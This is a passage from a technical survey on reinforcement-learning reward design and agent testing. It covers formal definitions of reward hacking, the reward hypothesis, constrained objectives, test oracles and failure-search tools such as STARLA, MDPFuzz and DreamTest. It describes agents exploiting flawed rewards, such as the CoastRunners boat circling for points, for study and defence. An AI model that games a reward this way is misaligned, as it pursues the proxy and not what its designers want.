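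A designer who can't write the exact reward might settle for a simpler one that at least never favours a worse policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of policy π under two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

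J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from one policy to the other improves one return and worsens the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, the pair of true reward and designer's reward is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more in truth. The pair is unhackable if the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, because the one unrewarded room is never worth more than a rewarded one.

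That holds only while the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, the same pair of rewards becomes hackable. For example, a policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected reward of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while a policy that always cleans just the kitchen has a reward of 0 and a true value of 1.

The main theorem applies in a finite environment to any set of policies that includes every small variation on some policy that gives each action a positive probability. If two rewards are unhackable on that set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all the policies in it identically. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, and each reward sets its own weights. Unless the two sets of weights produce the same ranking, some small shift in those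 visits raises one return and lowers the other. Keeping only policies that score nearly the best possible doesn't help, because that set still contains all the small variations on some such policy.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and doesn't give them all the same return. The partner may not be a simplification (a reward that treats some unequal policies as equal and otherwise keeps the ranking), because some rewards have no useful one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of the existence proof, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. It also extends the main result to simulators, showing that even with a perfect reward, a simulator with slightly wrong physics will almost always rank some pair of policies the wrong way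 round.

An agent could exploit a hackable reward but won't necessarily do so. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since it counts reversals of any size and includes policies that training would never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test that designers can hope to pass. Under this test, hacking occurs only if the policy optimised for the simpler reward does worse on the true reward than some baseline policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected rewards pass this test under its assumptions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against a whole set of plausible rewards so that it can't exploit the flaws of a single one.

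### The case for reward

Against all this stands the reward hypothesis, stated by Richard Sutton in 2004: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a designer's preferences for this to hold. The preferences are over prospects, meaning probability distributions over histories, and they must satisfy five conditions:

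- Completeness: the designer can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, so it can shrink a preference but never reverse it.

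If and only if all five hold, there is a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, that ranks every prospect as the designer does.

The delivery robot example violates the last condition, because which side is better at the corner depends on what the robot did at the doorway. Bowling and colleagues trace one of Abel's counterexamples to the same condition. They also let the reward depend on what the designer observes, which can include a record of the past. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles imply, because a reward can express such a task once that record is included.

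The risk check on driving rewards assumes continuity. A designer who thinks no gain in convenience justifies any chance of killing a pedestrian rejects continuity, so no reward can exactly match that designer's preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the reward hypothesis leaves no room for values that cannot be compared or measured on one scale.

These objections hardly matter for most of the failures testers look for, such as touching lava or hitting a car, because the state shows the event and a Markov reward can therefore penalise it. But the theorem only proves that a reward exists for preferences the designer has already fully worked out. Designers can still fail to write that reward. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study knew exactly what they wanted and still chose the wrong four reward values.

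### A limit instead of a price

Many designers would rather not put a price on a crash. They want the car to drive as well as it can while crashing no more than a certain amount. A constrained Markov decision process expresses this with a cost function alongside the reward. With J_R for the expected return, J_C for the expected total cost and d for the limit, the problem is:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

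If each crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting, J_C is simply the probability of a crash. The usual way to solve the problem is through its Lagrangian, which brings the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ [ J_C(π) − d ]

The training program improves the policy for the current λ. It then raises λ if the expected cost is above d, or lowers it, but never below zero, if the expected cost is below d. For any fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per crash. The designer sets a tolerable crash rate, and the program searches for the matching penalty.

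Suppose a car can take a fast route, worth 100 with a 2% chance of a crash, or a slow route, worth 90 with no chance of one, and its crash rate must not exceed 1%. If the penalty for a crash is below 500, the fast route scores higher, so the car always takes it and breaks the limit. If the penalty is above 500, the car always takes the slow route. The best solution within the limit is to choose the route by tossing a coin, which gives an average return of 95 and a crash rate of exactly 1%. No fixed penalty makes the coin toss the single best choice, because even at 500 every other mixture of the two routes scores the same.

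The coin toss also shows how a limit breaks the independence condition. Under the limit, the slow route is better than the fast one, which is not allowed. But mixing each route half and half with the slow route reverses the preference, because the mixture that contains the fast route is allowed and is better than the slow route alone. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can fall outside the reward hypothesis. Skalse and colleagues list constrained learning as one alternative to maximising a reward.

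But the car in this example still crashes as often as the limit allows, because the limit applies to an average and crashing less would reduce its return. Limiting the average also doesn't control who bears the risk. A car could meet a 1% limit even if all its crashes were with cyclists, unless someone had thought to set a separate limit for them. Someone must also choose what to limit. A limit on collisions might have kept the CoastRunners boat from ramming its rivals, but the boat could still have gone round in circles.

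Very low limits are hard to enforce during training. If the car's true crash rate is exactly at a limit of one in 10,000 episodes, most batches of 2,048 episodes contain no crash, and the program lowers λ after each of them. A single crash in a batch puts the measured rate at about five times the limit. *Position* (2025) argues that deep learning should use constraints in place of fixed penalties, but it acknowledges that the solvers may oscillate or even diverge, and that a system that meets its constraints in training may break them on new cases. It adds, fairly, that penalties generalise no better.

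### Rules about sequences of events

Temporal logic lets the designer write the requirement as a rule about the whole run. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the rule for the lava room is:

G ¬lava ∧ F goal

One example of a rule is that the agent must never be in lava and must eventually reach the goal. Software can turn many such rules into a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks the run and gives the rewards. Its current state provides the memory that a Markov reward lacks. For the delivery robot, three states would be enough: no side chosen yet, keeping left, and keeping right.

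A reward machine is a finite-state machine, so it can't count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that need counting. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, which can let a search-and-rescue agent, for example, remember its way in and retrace it.

A formal rule is easier to inspect than a list of weights, but the agent still has to learn to follow it from rewards. The rule also depends on how its basic terms are defined and detected. A grid world can identify "lava" without error, but for a term such as "too close to the cyclist", someone has to choose a distance and the car has to measure it.

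## How can a test tell that an agent has misbehaved?

Without a list of correct actions or hand-labelled decisions, a tester needs another way to decide whether a run is wrong. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. The tester can define failure conditions, set a minimum return, compare the agent with a better policy, or compare the agent's behaviour in related situations. These methods can give different results for the same run. Some miss misbehaviour, and others count failures that no policy could have avoided as the agent's fault.

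### Written failure conditions

Kang and colleagues use written conditions in all three of their environments. In MountainCar, for example, a run fails unless the car's position exceeds 0.5 within 200 steps.

A program can check such conditions automatically, but it misses any misbehaviour the tester did not write down. A BipedalWalker run fails only if the robot falls within 300 steps, so a robot that stands still passes, and so does one that falls at step 301. A CARLA car passes even if it runs every red light, as long as it hits nothing and arrives on time.

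The tester also decides what counts as a failure, and that choice can determine whether an agent looks faulty. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested an agent on Cart-Pole, where it balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 steps. They counted a failure only when the cart went too far, because running off the track could cause damage. Their agent kept the pole up for only 124 steps on average, but runs that ended because it dropped the pole did not count as failures.

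They made a similar choice in their version of Mountain Car, where failure means crossing the left-hand border. A car that rocks back and forth in the valley until time runs out would pass their test but fail Kang and colleagues' test.

### Returns below a threshold

Checking an episode's total reward against a chosen threshold can catch poor behaviour that nobody described in advance. Zolfagharian and colleagues call an episode a reward fault if its total reward is at or below the threshold, as when a driverless car arrives an hour late. They call it a functional fault if it contains a state that breaks a requirement, such as stopping at stop signs, whatever the reward. A car that doesn't stop may well receive a higher reward than the late one because it arrives sooner.

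In the main example, a car on a motorway earns 1 for each step above 60 miles per hour and loses 1 for each step below. An episode ends after ten seconds or at a collision, and a return below 100 counts as a reward fault. Suppose the car takes 20 steps a second. If it drives at a constant 25 miles per hour, its return is −200, which is a reward fault even though nothing unsafe happened. If it drives at 90 and hits another vehicle after nine seconds, its return is 180 and it passes. With a penalty of 50 for the collision, its return would be 130 and it would still pass.

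A reward threshold also cannot detect misbehaviour when the reward is faulty. The CoastRunners boat outscored human players while going in circles, so it would have passed any reasonable threshold.

The two kinds of fault can be hard to separate. A Mountain Car agent loses 1 point for every step it takes, so failing to reach the goal within 200 steps is the same as earning −200. By these definitions, the Mountain Car "crashes" in the fuzzer comparison are reward faults. Zolfagharian and colleagues consider functional faults more critical, and their search method, STARLA, looks only for those.

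Neither a threshold nor a written condition accounts for how hard the starting state was. If a test starts with a car at full speed one metre behind a parked lorry, the car will crash under any policy.

### Comparing the agent with a better policy

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, therefore count a state as a bug only if some other policy would do better from there. Write V(π, s) for how well policy π does from state s, and V*(s) for the best that any policy could do. Then s is a bug in π if

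|V(π, s) − V*(s)| > 0

V measures whatever the tester cares about, which can differ from the training reward. For example, if a car is trained to drive quickly and safely, the tester can set V to 0 if the car crashes during a run and 1 if it doesn't.

This definition applies to everything the agent does from s onwards, because checking actions one at a time can miss misbehaviour. Suppose an agent is in one of two connected rooms, each with its own exit, and only has to get out eventually. In either room, a successful policy could start by walking to the other room, since the agent can leave from there. But an agent that makes this move in both rooms walks back and forth forever.

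V*(s) is hard to compute because doing so means solving the planning problem, and people mostly train policies for problems too large to solve that way. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore look for partial oracles, which can confirm some bugs but not all.

A quick estimate of the best possible result provably cannot confirm a bug by itself. The tester also has to find a better solution than the agent's. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to reach a goal, and a quick calculation shows that no route is shorter than 12. The shortest route might still be 20 steps, so the agent may have done nothing wrong. Finding a route of 17 steps would show that the agent wasted at least three.

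One of their oracles looks for a better solution by trying sequences of up to two actions and then running the agent's own policy from each state it reaches. If one of these runs succeeds where the original failed, the failure was avoidable. The researchers tried it on trained policies for ten planning problems, such as stacking blocks. It confirmed 98% of the policy's failures as bugs in a transport problem but only 20% in a problem called VisitAll, although every failure in both problems was avoidable.

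In some of the other problems, almost none of the states where the policy failed were solvable, so a tester who counted every failure as a bug would have been wrong about nearly all of them. For three of these problems, the researchers wrote programs that determined exactly which states were solvable. In one block-stacking problem, only 1.1% of the states where the policy failed had a solution, and in a problem called Spanner, none did. The test states came from short random walks, many of which had evidently made the goal unreachable before the policy took over.

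Kang and colleagues use a simpler comparison. They count a failure only if a second, independently trained policy, which they call the validation policy, completes the task in the same configuration. For each environment, they chose the available policy that failed least often in random testing. These policies failed in 0% of random tests for MountainCar and BipedalWalker and 2.5% for CARLA.

When the validation policy succeeds, it shows that the task was possible, or at least possible with some luck if the environment is random. Its failure is weak evidence that the task was impossible, yet the rule discards every failure that the two policies share, including those a third policy could have avoided. In CARLA, the tested agent failed in 7.2% of random configurations and the validation policy failed in 2.5%. If the agent also failed in all of that 2.5%, the rule would discard about a third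 of the agent's failures.

The actual loss in random testing was probably smaller, because 6.6% of randomly generated CARLA tests in the main experiment still counted as failures after the check. But fuzzers search for difficult configurations, where the validation policy may fail more often. Shared failures may also be important. If two driving agents trained in the same simulator both misjudge cyclists at dusk, this rule will treat the resulting collisions as unfair tests.

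### Comparing the agent with itself

Metamorphic testing needs neither the right answer nor a second policy. The tester runs the same program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Gross and colleagues define a metamorphic relation for a program P as a rule of the form

if r_in(x, y), then r_out(P(x), P(y))

Here r_in is a relation between the inputs x and y, and r_out is the relation that must then hold between the outputs.

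*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates this with a program that computes factorials. Since (n + 1)! = (n + 1) × n!, the output for 6 should be six times the output for 5. If the program returns 120 for 5 and 700 for 6, a tester who knows neither factorial can still tell that at least one answer is wrong. But satisfying the relation doesn't prove that the program is right, since a program that always returns 0 also satisfies it.

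The obvious way to apply metamorphic testing to an agent is to relate its actions in different situations. Gross and colleagues suggest doubling the gravity for a landing spaceship and checking that the agent uses more thrust. Mazouni and colleagues describe DeepRoad, a tool that adds rain or snow to images of a driving scene and checks that the network's output stays the same. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) mentions a rule from other work on driving, that a car should slow down by 25% in the rain. A network that controls speed can't satisfy both driving rules. Testers still need to know quite a lot about the right action to write such relations. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) discusses general patterns that help testers find suitable relations.

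Eniser and colleagues avoid the problem by relating whole runs. If an agent can handle a task but fails an easier version of it, the failure was avoidable. They call state t a relaxation of state s if, for every policy that starts from s, there is one that starts from t and succeeds at least whenever the first does. Write P(π, s) for the probability that policy π fails from s, and P*(s) for the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the agent fails more often from the easier state, then

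P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t)

The first inequality holds because t is easier, the second holds because no policy can do better than the best one, and the tester observed the third. Together they show that the agent fails from t more often than it has to.

In the Highway game, the agent drives along a two-lane road by changing lanes and speed. The other cars never change lanes or speed, so removing one of them from the road ahead makes the task easier. Any sequence of moves that was safe with that car present is still safe without it. If the agent gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, the crash was the agent's fault.

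Highway is small enough for the researchers to work out exactly which states were bugs. Each set of test states contained 589 bugs on average, and the metamorphic oracle found 553 of them. The researchers also tried a faster version that compares single runs with the simulator's random draws fixed. It found 71 of the 80 failures that were avoidable under those draws. A cruder rule, which flags an agent that changes its action when the task gets easier, found only 40.

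A failure under one set of random draws is weaker evidence of misbehaviour than a higher failure rate. For example, changing lanes may be the safest choice on average and still lead to a crash when a fast car happens to join the road. This difference hardly mattered in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft on uneven ground, because 98% of the failures that the faster version flagged also passed the comparison of failure rates.

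The LunarLander results also show why avoidability matters. The agent was well trained, averaging a reward of 175 out of a possible 200, yet at least half of its failures in the test states were unavoidable. As in the planning problems, random walks had produced many of those states.

The proof assumes exact failure probabilities, but the researchers estimated each one from 50 runs. They compared each test state with up to 500 harder versions, so at least one harder version could easily have a lower measured failure rate than the test state by chance. The slower oracle may therefore have classified some failures the agent could not avoid as misbehaviour. Holding the random draws fixed avoids this error.

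The method also depends on the supposedly easier task being easier. Removing a car from the road clearly makes driving easier. For LunarLander, the researchers lowered the ground to give the craft more time, and for BipedalWalker, they smoothed the terrain. Both changes seem reasonable, but the tester has to judge whether they make the task easier.

Even a perfect relaxation exposes only inconsistent agents. If an agent crashes in both heavy and light traffic, there is no success to compare the failure with, so the oracle flags no bug. The two versions also have to be close in difficulty, because the agent will probably succeed at the easier one if it is much easier, and will probably fail at both if the harder one is much harder.

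Eniser and colleagues designed their relaxations by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) derives them automatically for planning problems, using simulation relations. Roughly, a state t simulates a state s if every move available from s has a counterpart from t, and the resulting states are related in the same way. The tester no longer has to decide which tasks are easier, but the method needs a formal model of the problem, which a driving simulator usually does not provide.

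### When the fault is outside the policy

A run can also go wrong, or appear to, because of the software around the agent. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) studies the connection between the code that runs the environment and the trainer, which collects experience and updates the policy. The two often run as separate programs, sometimes on different machines. If an observation arrives one step late or a reward gets lost, training may continue without an error message.

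Gou and Lu deliberately introduced such faults while training agents on four simulated control tasks. For example, they replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros or old values, or reported that an episode had ended when it had not. Each fault changed anywhere from one to all of the values it could affect.

The learning curves, which plot return during training, were a poor way to detect faults. Unless a fault affected every value, checking that the return had risen by a set amount caught at most 10% of faulty runs. Comparing the final return with those of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. Even when every value was wrong, the first check caught fewer than half of the runs.

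A test that uses a return threshold can pass a poor agent when a fault corrupts the rewards. On the Pendulum task, the best possible return is 0 and ordinary returns are negative. When a fault replaced every reward with zero, the training log showed a perfect score. The same agents scored between −1,196 and −1,639 when the researchers ran them in a copy of the environment without the fault.

However, most of the faults did not noticeably harm the agent. Of the 728 runs that had a fault in the connection and passed both checks on the learning curve, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average. The faults usually changed the final weights, and faults in the rewards also changed the recorded returns, but the agents still learned the task. The tasks were simple simulations with frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu warn that the result may not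 hold for sparse rewards, camera images or real robots.

They tested a remedy that records every step on both sides of the connection and compares the two records. It caught all 585 faulty runs in which they used it, and identified the step and the value where each fault began. It was bound to work in principle, since they define a fault here as a difference between the two sides. The more useful finding is that it added only about 3% to the training time on Pendulum. It can't detect a mistake inside the environment, such as wrong physics, because both records would agree.

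Such faults also occur by accident. In one mode of Gymnasium 1.3, a widely used library of environments, the episode statistics left out the first reward of nearly every episode. An older version of PettingZoo, a library for tasks with several agents, converted some continuous actions to whole numbers. Such a fault could make a car turn by the wrong amount even when the agent chose the right steering angle.

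A tester can check whether the policy caused a failure by rerunning the failing case in a clean environment. If the failure disappears, the policy probably didn't cause it. If it remains, the fault is in the weights, but the training software may have introduced it, and retraining with the same software could introduce it again.

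## How do search methods find an agent's failures?

Random testing chooses each test configuration without using earlier results. It can run for days without finding a failure if the agent rarely fails, like the simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes. A search method chooses what to run using extra information, which may come from the task, the agent's returns, its Q values or its training log. The information used affects which agents a tester can examine and which failures the search finds.

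### Starting the agent where a solver had to turn back

Failures are more likely where the agent has little room for error. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) look for such places by solving the task without the agent, using depth-first search. The search follows one sequence of actions until it reaches an unsafe state, backs up to the last state with an untried action, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. The places where it had to back up become tests.

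Take a small room in which the agent can move only right or down:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | floor | floor | lava |
| 2 | floor | floor | lava | lava |
| 3 | floor | floor | floor | goal |

If the program always tries right before down, the search goes like this:

1. From A1 it moves right to B1, C1 and D1. D1 is lava, so it backs up to C1.
2. From C1 it moves down to C2, which is also lava. C1 has no other moves, so the program marks it as a dead end and backs up to B1.
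3. From B1 it moves down to B2 and then right to C2. That is lava again, so it backs up to B2.
4. From B2 it moves down to B3, then right to C3 and the goal at D3.

The route that worked is right, down, down, right, right. Two squares on it, B1 and B2, are boundary states. The task is still solvable from a boundary state, but one wrong move makes failure certain. Moving right from B2 puts the agent in lava, while moving right from B1 takes it to C1, where it is still on floor but has no way out.

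To test the agent at B2, the tester replays the first two moves of the route and then lets the agent choose its own moves. The run has to be long enough for a mistake to show, because an agent that goes right from B1 reaches lava only on its second move. The researchers also start tests a few steps before or after each boundary state on the route.

Another set of tests forces every combination of the last k actions before a boundary state. These tests can be unfair to the agent. With k = 1, one test for B2 forces a move right from B1 and then gives the agent control at C1, where no policy could succeed. The researchers discard a test only if the forced moves repeatedly end the episode, so they would keep this one.

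In a random environment, the program has to repeat each action to see all its outcomes. If the rarest outcome has probability p, the number of repetitions needed to see it with confidence c is

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 and 90% confidence, n is 22. For an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 tries, n is about 23,000 for every action in every state, so in practice the method will miss dangers that depend on very unlikely events.

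Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested agents that played Super Mario Bros. with different sets of moves. After 80,000 training episodes, an agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed 10% of the boundary tests, while the agent with the most moves failed about 38%. Starting tests near a boundary state instead of exactly on it exposed further failures. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

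These percentages don't measure how often an agent fails in ordinary play, because it may never reach the states where the tests begin. In the small room, an agent that first goes down the left-hand side never visits B1 or B2. The researchers think a safe agent should cope with any situation it faces. That standard is reasonable if something outside the agent's control, such as a slippery floor, could put it in those states.

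The same team also used search to look for poor play. They started from the solver's route and ran a genetic algorithm for 50 generations to produce action sequences that earned high rewards and visited new states. The tester then replayed part of a sequence, let the agent finish, and compared the agent's total reward with what the rest of the sequence would have earned. At first, only the well-trained agent with two moves earned more than the sequences.

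The tester doesn't need access to the agent's weights, but does need a simulator that can replay actions and report whether a run succeeded, partly succeeded or became unsafe. The main restriction is that the task must be one a program can solve by search. The tests also cover only one configuration, such as a single Mario level.

### Joining parts of past episodes

STARLA, a genetic algorithm by Zolfagharian and colleagues, starts from episodes the agent has already played. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, favours those with the best scores, and makes new ones by joining two candidates or altering one. In STARLA, each candidate is a whole episode, a list of states and actions.

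Two parts of different episodes fit together only if the first stops roughly where the second starts. STARLA treats states s₁ and s₂ as the same if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and d sets how coarse the grouping is. With d = 1, a state with Q values of 7.2 and 6.8 matches one with 7.9 and 6.1, because both pairs round up to 8 and 7. In Cart-Pole, this grouping reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 groups. Two physically different states can match if the agent's expected return for each action is about the same in both.

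The algorithm favours episodes on three grounds:

- a low total reward;
- a high predicted probability that the episode contains a fault;
- a small average gap between the probabilities of the agent's first and second choices of action, because a slight change could then make it act differently.

The prediction comes from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its input is an unordered list of the groups of states that appear in the episode. For Cart-Pole, the researchers trained and tested it on 1,500 random runs of the finished agent and 611 episodes from the agent's training, mostly from the later stages. With d = 1, it classified 97% of held-out episodes correctly. With 195,073 groups, accuracy was 63%, slightly worse than labelling every episode faultless. With only four groups, it was 77%.

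The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the forest's input is the whole episode, including the moments before the cart leaves the track. This kind of prediction is enough for the search, though, which uses it to score joined episodes without running them. The search does run the agent when it alters an episode, for example by shifting the cart or tilting the pole slightly at one step and letting the agent continue from there.

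At the end, the program runs the most promising episodes to check that they fail. If the agent picks a different action from the one in the episode, the program gives it the episode's recorded state in place of the real one. The program discards the episode only if the agent still picks a different action. The agent may therefore have been acting on a false observation in some of the confirmed failures.

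Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by arguing that real sensors are noisy and that the swapped states were similar. In Cart-Pole, 94% of the pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance compares only the proportions between the numbers in each state. If the cart's distance from the centre doubles from one unit to two, and the speeds and the angle also double, the cosine distance between the two states is zero.

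With the same number of executed episodes, STARLA found an average of 2,367 faulty episodes in Cart-Pole, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In Mountain Car, it found 466, compared with 390. This comparison leaves STARLA's initial random episodes out of the number executed. When they are included, its lead falls from 32% to 25% in Cart-Pole and from 19% to 11% in Mountain Car.

Failures were also easy to find without a search. About a third of random episodes failed in Cart-Pole and 13% failed in Mountain Car, so these results are weak evidence about agents that fail once in thousands of episodes.

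STARLA can also help a developer trace failures to faults. The researchers trained decision trees to separate faulty episodes from good ones, then read off the rules. In one Cart-Pole rule, the cart is near the right-hand edge and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent has to push right to catch the pole and runs off the track. The rule also requires that the episode contain no earlier state in which the pole leaned mildly and the cart still had room to correct it. One such rule might describe hundreds of failing episodes.

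STARLA needs the agent's Q values, some of its training episodes, a fixed list of actions and a simulator that can continue from an altered state. Zolfagharian and colleagues call this "data-box" testing because it uses the training data but not the network's internals. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* classes STARLA as white-box, which seems more accurate because it uses Q values.

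### Mutating the starting state

In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) change only the starting state and let the agent play every run in full, which avoids stitched-together episodes. They count crashes instead of odd actions, and an experiment in CARLA supports this choice. When they forced a driving agent to steer fully left or fully right in one frame out of 100, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. Even when they did this in half of the frames, only 11.5% of runs ended in one.

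Their fuzzer works like this:

1. It samples starting states at random for two hours. These are the first seeds.
2. It runs the agent from each seed and from a slightly changed copy, and calculates how sensitive the return is to the change.
3. It picks a seed, with more sensitive seeds more likely to come up, and changes it a little. It also checks that the result is a valid starting state.
4. It runs the agent. If the agent crashes, the starting state goes on the list of failures.
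5. If the agent does not crash, the new state becomes a seed when its return is lower than the old seed's, or when the run passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states. The program then goes back to step 3.

If G is the return from the seed, G′ the return from the changed copy and ‖Δ‖ the size of the change, the sensitivity is

|G − G′| / ‖Δ‖

If moving a car by 0.1 metres lowers the return from 100 to 60, the sensitivity is 400. If the same move from another seed lowers the return only to 98, the sensitivity is 20, and the fuzzer picks that seed one-twentieth as often.

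To judge whether a run is unfamiliar, the fuzzer estimates how densely earlier runs cover the same sequence of states. Comparing a new run with every stored run would be slow. Since each state depends only on the one before, the fuzzer can instead build up the density of a whole run from single states and pairs of consecutive states:

p(s₀, …, sₙ) = p(s₀) × the product over t of p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

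It estimates both densities with mixtures of bell curves, which it updates as unfamiliar runs come in. In Pang and colleagues' example, the threshold is 0.01, so a run with a density of 0.008 counts as unfamiliar and its starting state becomes a seed. The update raises the density there to 0.048, so similar runs no longer count as unfamiliar. Scoring a driving run this way took 0.25 seconds regardless of how many runs came before it, while comparing it with 3,000 stored runs took 157 seconds.

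Pang and colleagues ran the fuzzer for 12 hours on each of five systems, three of them trained with reinforcement learning. It found an average of 162 crashes from about 3,500 mutated starting states for a CARLA driving agent, and 124 from about 6,600 for a BipedalWalker agent. In a game where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, it found 81 from about 531,000.

The density estimate helped the fuzzer find more crashes in all five systems. It helped most clearly with an aircraft collision-avoidance system trained by supervised learning. The fuzzer found almost nothing new after four hours when guided by returns alone, and it soon ran out of seeds. With the density estimate, it found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours.

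The original experiment did not include an equal 12 hours of random testing. Two hours of random sampling for the CARLA agent produced only one crash. At that rate, 12 hours would have produced about six, although a rate based on one crash is very uncertain. The comparison may also overstate the fuzzer's advantage, because many of its 162 crashes may be small variations on one another.

MDPFuzz treats the agent as a black box. The tester has to set the starting state, observe the states that follow and obtain the return, but does not need the agent's weights or training data. The drawback is that the tester has to run the agent from every candidate starting state.

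### Predicting failures without running the agent

A surrogate model predicts whether the agent will fail and takes little compute to run, so a search can use it to reject most candidates without running the agent on them. Uesato and colleagues trained one to estimate the agent's probability of failure from the starting conditions of an episode. The model needs examples of failure to learn from, and a well-trained agent produces almost none, so they used a "continuation approach", which learns from episodes the agent played during training, when it was weaker and failed more often.

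The tester can then draw a large pool of starting conditions, rank them by predicted probability of failure, and run the agent on the highest-ranked ones. On the two tasks Uesato and colleagues studied, random evaluation needed 198 and 3,100 times as many samples to find failures as this method did.

The approach assumes that the final agent still struggles where its weaker versions did. If training introduced a new fault near the end, the log may contain few or no examples of it. The log may also include failures caused by random exploratory actions that the final agent would not take.

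Ranking can only select from configurations that have already been sampled. Indago, the tool Biagiola and Tonella (2023) present in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, searches for others that are more likely to make the agent fail. It trains a classifier on the configuration and outcome of each training episode, giving extra weight to failures because they are rarer. If there are too few failures, it can instead learn a continuous measure of how close the agent came to failing.

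One of their tasks is parking a car. A configuration lists the target space, the car's starting direction, the spaces other cars occupy and the starting position, for example:

target 20, direction 0.0, cars in {3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19}, position (0, 0)

Suppose the agent failed here early in training but now parks successfully. Indago can start its search from this old failure. It calculates the gradient of the predicted failure with respect to each setting, then changes the setting with the largest gradient so that the prediction rises. If that setting is the car's direction, the search might change it from 0.0 to 0.5, so that the car faces the opposite way. The agent now has to turn the car round before parking and may fail.

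Indago checks that each change leaves the task solvable, for instance by never putting a parked car in the target space. It repeatedly moves to the neighbouring configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure, and runs the agent only on the final one. This method, called hill climbing, can get stuck where every small change lowers the prediction. Indago also offers a genetic algorithm, which combines settings from two configurations.

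Indago found 50% more failures overall than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues in tests on parking, humanoid and self-driving car agents. The agents' behaviour in those failures was also 74% more diverse, as measured by clustering.

Indago needs the log of configurations and outcomes, and the ability to set the configuration. It doesn't need the agent's weights, because the gradients come from the classifier. But this kind of classifier predicts the outcome from the starting configuration without modelling what the agent does in between.

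Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, fill that gap with a world model, a network that predicts how a run will unfold. They train it on every step in the training log, including observations, actions and rewards. Given an untried configuration, the model works as follows:

1. It converts the configuration into an initial internal state.
2. It predicts the agent's next action, having learned from the log to imitate the agent.
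3. It predicts the next internal state, the probability that the episode ends there, and how likely such an ending is to be a failure.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the imagined run has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

The score of an imagined run is a weighted sum. For each step, the model multiplies the probability that the run ends there by the predicted failure at that step. Suppose a run ends at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability 0.5 if it gets that far, and otherwise at step 3. The probabilities of ending at the three steps are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If the failure predictions are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is

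0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.56

The model predicts several runs for each configuration and averages their scores, because its predictions include random draws. A search then looks for high-scoring configurations, and the tester runs the real agent on those with the highest scores.

Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 simulator runs and counted only new failures, because a search that starts from known failures can find them again. They paired each surrogate with several searches. With its best search, an average of ten DreamTest models found 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for a humanoid and 12.2 for DonkeyCar, a simulated car that steers from camera images. The best results with other surrogates were 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The humanoid difference could be due to chance.

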